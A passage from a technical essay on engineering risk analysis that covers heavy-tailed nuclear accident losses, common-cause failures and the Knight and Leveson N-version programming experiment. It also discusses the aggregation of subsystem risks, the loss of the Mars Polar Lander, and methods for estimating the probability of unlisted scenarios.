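Sornette and colleagues emphasise that raising β and Λ by only about 5% each turns the predicted losses into the recorded ones. The arithmetic is correct, but "5%" understates how serious the error in β is. The chance that safeguards stop the chain at any given level falls from 10% to 5%, half of what was expected, so the chain continues for 19 further levels on average instead of 9.

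The fit is also fairly loose. The recorded losses have an exponent of 0.7 when measured directly and 0.54 in the fitted model. These are compatible, since the stated uncertainty in β and Λ allows values from about 0.3 to 0.8. But the model's levels are hard to match to anything in a real plant. With Λ at 1.10, the damage done at each level takes about 24 levels to grow tenfold, and no reactor has 24 successive barriers. Sornette and colleagues present the model as a coarse average, not a description of actual accidents. It explains how a small error can become a large one, but an analyst could not determine β from a plant diagram.

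### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Sornette and colleagues say that the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. The two curves may also measure different things. The database includes lost production and damage to the plant. An accident can cost the owner a billion dollars in repairs and lost electricity while doing little harm beyond the site, and an analysis of harm to the public would exclude most of that cost. Part of the hundredfold gap may therefore come from counting different losses. The predictions were also decades old, and specialists already accepted that such curves might underestimate extreme events.

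The database combines several types of nuclear facility, built at different times. If larger facilities have larger accidents, the combined losses can look heavy-tailed even if no single type has a heavy tail. Sornette and colleagues had too few events to separate the types.

They did compare different periods. The database has about 0.55 incidents a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. (They describe the fall after Chernobyl as roughly 70%, but these rates imply about 40%.) The distribution of losses did not change significantly. They infer that the industry had become better at preventing incidents but no better at keeping them from getting worse. In the model, this would mean fewer initiating events but no fall in β. That would be important, but the first period contains only about a dozen incidents,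 too few to reveal anything but a drastic change.

Selective reporting could also exaggerate the tail. Sovacool searched archives, newspapers and press wires, which are more likely to mention an expensive accident than a cheap one. With an exponent of 0.7, about one in five events above a given size is more than ten times that size. If the search found all of these larger events but only half of the others, the true proportion would be one in nine and the exponent would be about 0.95, still just below the boundary of 1.

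The estimate for the largest losses depends on few cases. The exponent is stable only for losses above about $30 million. With an exponent of 0.7, about one in 12 of those losses would exceed $1 billion, so even if all 99 events had cost more than $30 million, only eight or nine would have exceeded $1 billion.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette analysed a set of events about twice as large in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They found that costly events had become rarer per reactor and, unlike the smaller study, that the distribution of losses had changed after Three Mile Island. The typical event became cheaper, but the tail became heavier, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined, so a revised cost for either one would change the results considerably. The larger study makes a heavy tail more credible,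 but it is not an independent check, because Sovacool had compiled the earlier database and Sornette had worked on the earlier analysis.

The most direct objection to an infinite average is that losses have a physical ceiling. An accident cannot destroy more than exists, and a reactor contains limited radioactive material. Any ceiling makes the average finite, but its value depends on where the ceiling is. Suppose losses start at $30 million and have an exponent of 0.7. If no accident can cost more than $300 billion, the average loss is about $1.5 billion. If the ceiling is $3 trillion, the average is about $3.1 billion. Only about one event in 630 would reach $300 billion, so a record of 99 or even 200 events provides very little evidence about which ceiling is right, even though the higher one doubles the average.

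## When can the risks of subsystems be added up?

A refinery or a spacecraft usually has many teams working on it, and each analyses the risk of its own part. Engineers use the term aggregation for combining these results into one figure for the whole system, and the natural way to do it is to add. Adding gives the right answer for expected losses if the analysts meet three conditions. For several other measures of risk, adding can give the wrong answer even if they meet all three.

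### Expected losses

Suppose a site has two tanks, and each burns about once in 1,000 years at a cost of £50 million. Over 10,000 years the owner should expect ten fires at each tank and £1 billion of damage, or £100,000 a year. This average is the same whether the two tanks always burn in the same years or never do. In symbols:

E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂]

Here L₁ and L₂ are the losses from the two tanks, and E is the average. The rule works for any number of parts and any dependence between them, provided the averages are finite. Whether they are finite is in doubt for the nuclear losses that Sornette and colleagues studied.

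To add up the risks of subsystems, analysts must measure each loss in the working system, with the other parts and the people behaving as they do in use. They must also include every scenario and count each loss exactly once. If a fire at one of two tanks damages the other, for example, both tanks' teams may count the damage, or each may leave it to the other.

In the tank example, the operator's override breaks the first condition and usually the third. The supplier might test the shutdown on a rig with nobody at the control panel, while a separate study of the operators might cover only how often they fail to act when the shutdown has failed. Neither team would then see an operator override a working shutdown, so their combined figures would give the £518 a year calculated earlier instead of about £26,000.

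If the teams measured their losses on the working site, adding them would be correct again, but the teams would have to agree on who reports the override, which costs about £25,900 a year. If the instrument and operations teams both include it, the total is about twice what it should be, and if each leaves it to the other, the total falls back to £518. Reactions like this are easy to miss because different people study the equipment and the operators.

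### Two safeguards failing together

If two safeguards, A and B, each fail on 1 demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.001 × 0.001 of demands, or one in a million. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the joint failure rate could fall in a much wider range.

The upper limit follows from the fact that every joint failure is also a failure of A. Joint failures therefore can't be more common than failures of A alone, so their probability is at most 0.001. It reaches that value if B fails exactly when A does. For the lower limit, start from the probability that at least one of them fails:

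P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

This can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. Here that comes to −0.998, which says nothing, and the lower limit is simply 0. The safeguards reach it if they never fail on the same demand. For any two failure probabilities p and q, the limits are:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

The true value could therefore be a thousand times the one calculated by assuming independence, or a million times with three such safeguards. Dependence has much less effect on the chance that *at least one* safeguard fails, which must lie between 0.001 and 0.002 for two safeguards. In a fault tree, multiplying probabilities at an AND gate can therefore greatly underestimate the risk, while adding them at an OR gate never underestimates it and, in this case, overestimates it by at most a factor of two.

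Engineers rarely have to accept the whole range, because they know something about what the safeguards share. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to use that knowledge. It divides the failures of each safeguard into two kinds. A fraction β comes from shared causes, such as a power cut or a bad batch of parts, which disable all the safeguards at once. The rest occur independently. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the cascade model.) For two safeguards:

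P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With three safeguards, the last term becomes a cube.

| β | Both of two fail (p = 0.001) | All of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With β at 10%, the third safeguard barely reduces the risk. Butler and Finelli worried about coincident failures in duplicated software, which correspond to a β of 1%. THERP's levels of dependence play a similar role to β for human errors.

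β is hard to estimate. With p at 0.001 and β at 10%, a joint failure occurs about once in 10,000 demands, so most sites never have one, and their analysts use a value from similar equipment elsewhere. The model is also crude with three or more safeguards, because it cannot represent a cause that disables only two of them. More elaborate models add a parameter for each such case, and each parameter also needs data.

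It also leaves out the override. The tank's shutdown does not fail when the operator overrides it, so a maintenance log would contain no joint failure of controller and shutdown. An analyst could use that log to estimate β and get a value close to zero, which would be correct for the equipment.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, the workaround that Butler and Finelli rejected, separate teams each write their own version of the same program, and the system usually takes a vote among the versions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether the versions failed independently.

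Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

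The individual versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The last column of the table is calculated from the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published for each version.

| Versions failing on the same test | Tests observed | Tests expected if independent |
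|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 1,255 | About 127 |
| Three or more | 704 | Fewer than 1 |

More than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson calculated that 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected if the versions failed independently.

The students had not copied from their classmates, since in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in versions from both universities. One Virginia version failed on 71 tests, and two California versions also failed on all 71. Many other pairs never failed together, so a single β would describe the collection badly.

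Some of the shared mistakes were understandable. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove the mistakes unique to one program and leave the shared ones.

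Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes the objections of the method's advocates at length, but it is one side's account. Algirdas Avizienis and his former students at UCLA argued that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six versions, where only one identical pair was among the 82 faults found before acceptance.

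Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team should have counted coincident failures instead of identical faults. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA papers gave no failure rates. Knight and Leveson also thought that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. Their own specification, which the critics called too short, left the methods to the programmers.

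Knight and Leveson had a strong case here, because a claim of independence needs a test of coincident failures, and their critics had not run one. A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did run such a test, with 20 programs. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that what works for hardware, where parts wear out independently, may not work for software. According to Knight and Leveson, the group also rejected independence. Better working methods may well reduce the number of shared faults, but multiplying failure probabilities requires the stronger claim that the programs fail independently.

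Whether disagreement between program versions counts as a failure depends on the application. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failed versions agree. If they disagree, the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has failed too. Two programs controlled Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Joseph's definition suits that case quite well, but it would not suit an aircraft that needs a command within a fraction of a second.

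Extra versions still helped in the experiment. The reply reports that a vote among three versions failed about 4 times in 100,000 tests, against 70 in 100,000 for one version alone, so voting cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 15. If the failures had been independent, the published rates imply that the vote would have failed about once in a million tests. An engineer who multiplied the versions' failure rates on that assumption would have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of 30 or more.

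Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had set, which was small. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. The argument went on for years. Michael Lyu, one of the critics, later returned to the subject with new data, and his paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation of faults debatable. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun producing many versions again because language models have made them easy to produce. However, versions from one model all have the same source, while Knight and Leveson's were written by different students.

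### Losses in a bad year

A company that sets money aside for accidents needs to know about bad years as well as average ones. It may use the 95% quantile of its yearly losses, which banks call value at risk. This is the smallest amount that would cover the losses in at least 95% of years.

Suppose two independent assets each have a 4% chance of losing 100 in a year. Each has a 96% chance of losing nothing, so the 95% quantile of its loss is 0. The chance that at least one loses 100 is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. Because this is more than 5%, the 95% quantile for the pair is 100. If two teams each correctly reported a 95% quantile of zero, adding their reports would wrongly suggest that the company needed no reserve to cover its losses in 95% of years.

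If the two assets always fail together, there is a 4% chance of losing 200 and a 96% chance of losing nothing, so the quantile for the pair drops back to 0. Complete dependence is therefore the most optimistic assumption for this quantile, although it is the most pessimistic assumption an analyst can make about two safeguards.

*Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (2013), by Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, describes a way to calculate the limits of such a figure for several hundred parts when analysts know the losses of each part but not the dependence between them. To find the highest possible quantile, analysts put the worst losses of each part in a table, with one column per part. They then reorder each column in turn so that its large losses stand beside small totals in the other columns, and repeat this until the row totals are as nearly equal as they can make them. The smallest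 row total then approximates the highest possible quantile. Roughly speaking, the worst arrangement spreads the losses so that as many bad years as possible just pass the threshold, instead of concentrating them in one catastrophe.

Suppose 50 subsystems each have a 0.5% chance of losing £1 million in a year. The expected total loss is £250,000 regardless of how the failures depend on one another, and the 99% quantile of each subsystem's loss is zero.

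| How the losses are related | 99% quantile of the total |
|---|---|
| All 50 always occur together | £0 |
| Independent | £2 million |
| Worst possible arrangement | £24 million |

In the worst arrangement, a shared cause occurs slightly more than once a century on average and disables 24 subsystems, a different set each time. It can't disable 25, because an average of 0.25 losses a year would limit the chance of such an event to 1% a year, and the chance has to be above 1% to change the quantile.

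Embrechts and colleagues found that knowing the joint behaviour of groups of parts can greatly lower the upper limit on total risk, while knowing only that parts tend to fail together usually lowers it little. This gives engineers a reason to test subsystems in combination rather than rely on a general estimate of how correlated they are.

Another remedy is to use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For each of the two assets it is 80, because a loss of 100 takes up four-fifths of that 5%. For the pair it is about 103 if they fail independently and 160 if they always fail together. The sum of the separate values, 160, is an upper limit however the failures are related, provided the average loss is finite. With a tail exponent of 0.7, the value measured for nuclear losses, the average loss is infinite and expected shortfall does not exist. A very high quantile for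 two independent plants is then about 2.7 times the quantile for one.

### Interactions that belong to no subsystem

These calculations all assume that each loss can be attributed to one part. A harmful interaction involves two or more parts, and often no team is responsible for looking for it. Fifty subsystems form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 groups of three. At an hour each, an engineer would need about 30 working weeks to check the pairs and ten years to check the groups of three.

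Suppose each of 50 teams shows that its own subsystem causes an accident only once in 100,000 years. Together, the subsystems would cause one accident in 2,000 years. But if 12 pairs of subsystems also interact in ways nobody listed, and each pair's interaction causes an accident once in 10,000 years, the true rate is about one in 590 years. About 70% of the risk comes from interactions that appear in none of the 50 teams' reports.

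Kaloudi and Li repeat Axelrod's claim that the risks of a complex system are greater than the sum of its components' risks. They offer no measurements to support it, and it can't be true of every system, because components also catch each other's errors. But it is a fair warning against adding up component risks without accounting for interactions.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost to one such interaction. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. It had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs to detect the ground, so that the software could switch off the descent engines. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, explained what the review board he chaired believed had happened:

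1. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. In tests on similar hardware, the jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal of touchdown.
2. The software accepted a signal as real if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and most of the false ones did.
3. Programmers had meant the software to ignore any signal from before it began checking for touchdown, at a height of 40 metres. Because of an error, it kept the early signal.
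4. At 40 metres the software would have used that signal to stop the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

A false signal while the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded did not harm the legs, and the program was supposed to stop the engines at touchdown, but the combination was harmful. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, rates the test of leg deployment as adequate and the test of touchdown sensing as inadequate, because the touchdown test did not show how the system would respond to a false signal while the legs unfolded.

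The three sensors also illustrate the difference between AND and OR. Having three made it unlikely that the lander would fail to detect the ground, since all three would have to miss it, but any one of them could stop the engines too early. If each had a 70% chance of giving a false signal that lasted long enough to do this, the chance of at least one such signal would be about 97%.

After losing another Mars spacecraft that September, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to draw up a fault tree for the landing. Their list of possible failures included this one, a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, then described the design and testing of the software, and the experts had no remaining concerns. In the terms used earlier, this was an underappreciated risk. Checking every pair of subsystems would have identified the same possible failure, and the experts might have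 been reassured in the same way.

The people building the lander had little chance to catch the error informally. According to JPL, many key areas had a single engineer, much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week, and communication between groups broke down. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that the false signals were known, but neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking that the system could withstand them.

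This is only a probable cause. To save money, the project had decided not to transmit data during the descent, so no flight record exists. The board found the evidence compelling but listed six other plausible causes, including a landing site too rough to survive.

### Why risk scores cannot be added

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating probabilities or losses for each part. They score each hazard for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and combine the two scores into a rating, commonly by multiplying them. A manager with 50 rated subsystems may then be tempted to add up the ratings.

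The scores are only ranks, and the steps between them can be very unequal. For example, each step on both scales might represent a tenfold increase, with likelihood running from once in 10,000 years (1) to once a year (5), and severity from £10,000 (1) to £100 million (5).

| Hazard | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 1 × 5 | 5 | £10,000 |
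| Middling accident | 3 × 3 | 9 | £10,000 |
| Frequent nuisance | 5 × 1 | 5 | £10,000 |
| Yearly disaster | 5 × 5 | 25 | £100 million |

The first three hazards have the same expected loss but different scores. Ten frequent nuisances together score 50, twice as much as the yearly disaster, but cause a thousandth of the loss.

The total also depends on how finely somebody divides the system. A hazard that occurs once in ten years and costs £1 million scores 4 × 3 = 12. If ten subsystems each account for a tenth of the occurrences, each one causes the hazard once in 100 years and scores 3 × 3 = 9. The total score rises from 12 to 90 although the risk is the same, while a manager who checks each subsystem against a limit of 10 finds that they all pass.

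*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a risk matrix can misrate individual hazards before anyone adds up their risks. It can give the same rating to hazards whose risks differ enormously, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones. Cox also found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, although international standards had encouraged their use. In petroleum engineering, a review in JPT found 30 papers that demonstrated a matrix and recommended matrices as best practice.

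*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems with risk matrices, including arithmetic on ranks, and advises replacing them with fully quantitative methods. That seems right when someone intends to add the figures. A matrix may do little harm in a first meeting about which hazards to study, if nobody treats the scores as amounts.

### When separation justifies the sum

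Engineers can reasonably divide a system into parts because they can design it so that few interactions between the parts remain. In the tank example, the override happens because the controller and the operator's display share a sensor. In the earlier figures, the display was stuck in 10% of controller failures, and half of operators then overrode the shutdown. If the display had its own sensor and were stuck in only 1 of 1,000 controller failures, overrides would cause 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 overflows a year, and the total would be 0.00015, or one in about 6,700 years. The calculated figure of 0.0001 would still be too low, but by a third instead of a factor of 51.

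Integrated tests, the other half of the defence, cover even the combinations that nobody listed. If engineers run the complete system 300 times without an accident, the 3/n rule puts the chance of an accident below about 1% per run. That limit applies to all 1,225 pairs and all 19,600 groups of three together.

It applies only to conditions like those in the tests, however, which is why JPL recommends that engineers "test as you fly, and fly as you test." Mars Polar Lander's false signals appeared in most leg deployments, so a single run of the landing software with the legs actually unfolding would very probably have exposed the error. NASA notes that engineers did not repeat the full deployment test after correcting some wiring. For interactions that are rare even in the right conditions, engineers would again need an impractical number of clean runs.

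Adding up subsystem risks is reasonable if the subsystems share no power, data or staff that could carry a failure from one to another, engineers have tested each remaining connection with both correct and incorrect signals, and they repeat the tests after every change. The risk target must also be modest enough for tests to show whether the system meets it.

People are the hardest part to separate. The tank's two sensors can have different makers, cables and power supplies, but the same technician may calibrate both, and one operator has to decide which to believe when they disagree. If the new sensor gives a false high reading every few weeks, the operator may learn to ignore it and rely on the old one, which can stick.

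## Can unknown behaviour be given a probability?

An analyst who suspects that a list of scenarios has gaps can keep searching, but no search can prove that the list is complete. The analyst can instead estimate the total probability of the missing scenarios without knowing what they are. Analysts have tried to base such estimates on the absence of surprises so far, the failure record of similar systems, the rate at which new kinds of event appear in a log, and how often risk arguments prove to be wrong.

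### A row for everything else

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study said they worried less about the scenarios it listed than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the same objection applies to any alternative, including not building reactors, because its list of scenarios would also be incomplete. This is a fair answer to someone who rejects reactors only because the list is incomplete, although some lists have bigger gaps than others.

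Kaplan and Garrick put unlisted scenarios in an extra category, row N + 1, after the N scenarios on the list. The analyst estimates its frequency with Bayes' theorem, as for any other row. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the analyst always has one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in this category has happened yet. If one had, analysts would have given it its own row.

The value of that evidence depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose a company has had no overflow of an unlisted kind in 20 tank-years. In a simple calculation that assumes an exponential prior distribution for the frequency of such overflows, an analyst who first expected one every m tank-years should now expect one every m + 20 tank-years.

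| Expected frequency at the start | After 20 tank-years without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 years | 1 in 30 years |
| 1 in 200 years | 1 in 220 years |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,020 years |

Although the most pessimistic analyst has learned a lot and the most optimistic one almost nothing, their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 300. Kaplan and Garrick hold that rational people with the same information must reach the same probabilities. But much of an analyst's information about what might be missing is general experience that colleagues do not share and that the analyst could hardly write down.

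A worse problem is that the evidence would look the same however often surprises occurred. Suppose a list omits 1,000 scenarios, each of which happens once in 1,000 years. The site then has about one surprise a year. After ten years, analysts have added ten scenarios to the list, and the remaining 990 have never occurred. By the 3/n rule, ten years without an event would suggest that these 990 have a combined frequency below 0.3 a year, but the true figure is 0.99. The rule fails because analysts add each scenario to the list once it occurs, so those still missing never have any recorded events.

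A site can avoid this mistake by fixing its list on a certain date and counting every later event that was not on it. This shows how often surprises occur, but row N + 1 also needs an estimate of impact, and events that have not happened provide no data on how much harm they would do.

### Subtracting the known from the total

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, begin instead with the total risk, which is the probability that a system fails from any cause. They observe that engineers often have a reasonable idea of this probability from the record of similar systems. Rockets, for example, have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so it would be reasonable to doubt that a new rocket will fail less than once in 500.

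In the fault tree, Everett and Dezfuli add a box for unknown causes and join it to the known ones with an OR. The system survives only if neither group of causes makes it fail. If the two groups are independent, the chances of surviving each can be multiplied:

1 − P(total) = (1 − P(known)) × (1 − P(unknown))

Rearranging this gives the unknown part:

P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) / (1 − P(known))

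If engineers believe the total probability of failure is 0.3 and the analysis finds 0.1 from known causes, the probability of failure from unknown causes is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. This is slightly more than 0.2 because some unknown causes would affect a system that had already failed from a known one.

Analysts should also revise their belief about the total risk after seeing the results of the analysis. How far they should revise it depends on how complete such analyses usually are, so Everett and Dezfuli introduce a completeness factor, P(known) / P(total), the share of the total risk that the analysis has found. In their example the factor averages 0.3, which they describe as roughly in line with NASA's guidelines for new systems built under moderate to significant time pressure. If the analysis finds a risk of 0.1, dividing by 0.3 gives a total of about 0.33. Combining this with the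 analyst's earlier belief that the total was 0.3 gives 0.32.

The example is easy because those two inputs were close from the start. Someone who thought analyses usually find 80% of the risk would put the total at only 0.125, given the same 0.1. Evidence for the factor comes from retrospective studies like the Shuttle's, which mostly concerned risks that engineers had identified but misjudged.

Everett and Dezfuli point out that leaving the factor out because it seems too speculative amounts to setting it at 1, the most optimistic choice available. Their method also counts successful flights as evidence against serious unknown causes, whereas those flights have little or no effect on the results of a standard PRA.

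They are less convincing when they argue that someone with no belief about the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. An engineer may know that every earlier list of causes for a type of plant had gaps without knowing how much risk the gaps added. If no closely similar system exists, there is no record from which to estimate the total.

For secondary behaviour, the main difficulty is the assumption of independence. Everett and Dezfuli defend it by arguing that engineers have investigated the known causes well enough to understand their implications, so any unknown causes are probably unrelated to them. But the tank's engineers knew that the controller could fail and still did not anticipate what the operator would do next.

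Even without independence, the subtraction still reliably gives the probability of failures that occur without any known cause. If the total is 0.3 and known causes account for 0.1, that probability is 0.2. The chance that an unknown cause is at work, alone or alongside a known one, could be anything from 0.2 to 0.3. The upper limit here is only 1.5 times the lower, but if the total were 0.1 and known causes accounted for 0.09, the range would be tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1.

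The assumption can also lead a site to underestimate a remedy. Suppose the tank's owner somehow learned the true overflow frequency of 0.0051 a year, subtracted the calculated 0.0001, and treated the remaining 0.005 as independent of everything on the list. Halving the number of controller failures would halve overflows, because every override begins with a controller failure, but the owner would calculate a reduction of only 1%.

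(Everett and Dezfuli do allow for a different kind of dependence. A badly managed project may have high risks of both kinds, so they can treat the uncertainties in the two probabilities as correlated. This links the estimates, but it does not let one failure set off another.)

Subtracting the predicted collision rate from the actual rate misses secondary behaviour that only makes a listed failure worse. When the Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian, it caused more harm but no further collision, so the dragging would not have changed the difference between the two rates.

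### Counting events that are the only one of their kind

A site with no similar sites to compare it with may still have its own log. Statisticians can use that log to estimate how likely the next event is to be of a kind never seen there. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), the method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Biologists now use it too. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) applies it to the share of a microbial community that belongs to species missing from a sample.

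Suppose a site has logged 400 abnormal events and sorted them into kinds, and 12 of those kinds have occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 12/400, or 3%.

To see why, imagine someone who has seen all but one of the 400 events in the log. The remaining event would be new to them only if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of 12 events. If the events could equally well have happened in any order, the chance that the last one was of a new kind is therefore about 12 in 400. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is almost the same.

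The algebra is short. Let kind j make up a share pⱼ of all events. The chance that it does not appear in n events is (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ, so the expected probability of all the unseen kinds is:

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is Σ npⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives:

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹

The exponents in the two sums differ only by one, which hardly matters in a long log. Nobody has to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

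The method works where the extra row failed. In the example with 1,000 missing scenarios, nearly all of the ten surprises in ten years were of different kinds, so the estimate is that almost every future surprise will be of a new kind, which is close to the true figure of 99%.

A log of 400 events gives a fairly rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error at about 0.61/n. For 400 events, that is a typical error of about four percentage points, which is more than the estimate. The worst case is a log in which over 40% of events are the only one of their kind. Only 12 of the 400 events here are, so the error is probably nearer one percentage point.

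Rare risks are harder to estimate. If every kind of event in the log appears at least twice, the estimated probability of an unseen kind is zero, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against giving unseen kinds a probability of zero. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that, even with more data, no method can always estimate the unseen probability to within an arbitrarily small percentage of its true value. The unavoidable error in the proof is tiny, so it matters less in practice than an estimate of zero. Statisticians can instead calculate an upper bound on the unseen probability, as *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) does, but only for independent events from a source that does not change.

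Human-machine systems often break both of those conditions. Suppose the site updated its control software before the last 50 events, and 8 of the 12 unique events came after the update. The rate of new kinds was then about 1% before the update (4 in 350) and 16% after it (8 in 50), so 3% describes neither period. Secondary behaviour also tends to occur in clusters. If nine of the 12 came from one afternoon, the site has had four separate surprises, and the next may bring several new kinds of event at once.

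The estimate also depends on how finely the person sorting the log divides events into kinds. If the only kinds were "equipment" and "people", no event would be unique and the estimate would be zero, whereas detailed enough descriptions would make every event unique and the estimate 100%.

An event can also be new to the log but already listed in the risk analysis, since most listed accidents have never happened at any given site. To estimate the chance that the next event is both new and unlisted, the site should count only the unique events that were absent from a list it had fixed beforehand. If there were five, that chance would be about 1.25%.

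None of these percentages measures how much harm an event would do. The next new kind of event could be a flickering display or a burning tank. A log of 400 events consists mostly of small ones, so even the average harm in the log is a poor guide to the harm a new kind of event could do.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some possible disasters have no log and no comparable systems, only a calculation showing that they are extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of the disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. Write X for the disaster, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is flawed". The probability that matters is then:

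P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and that, if it is, the probability of the disaster is 1 in 1,000. The chance of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, bringing the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

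A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of one kind of catastrophe below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the claimed risk.

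The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to notice if they had. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction. Their own limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

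The risk from a possible error in the reasoning can be far larger than the risk being estimated. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Even if there is only a one in a million chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the possible error adds 10⁻¹² to the probability of disaster, which is at least 10²⁸ times the claimed figure.

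Ord and colleagues argue that if a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in it is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. They agree that in general a flaw could just as easily mean a lower risk. Even if there is a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong and the report's figure should stand, they calculate that the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

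The main weakness is P(X | ¬A), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part to estimate. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000 and changes only P(X | ¬A).

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The formula therefore gives a strong reason to distrust the original figure of one in a billion, but it does not provide a replacement that people would agree on.

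It is easier to use on a more ordinary system, such as the tank. Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those of theory, model and calculation, and a missing row in the event tree is a flaw in the model. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the tree lacks a row as important as the override. The estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.0051 = 0.0011 overflows a year, 11 times the calculated figure. The company could gather evidence for the 20% by comparing old risk analyses with what later happened at the same sites.

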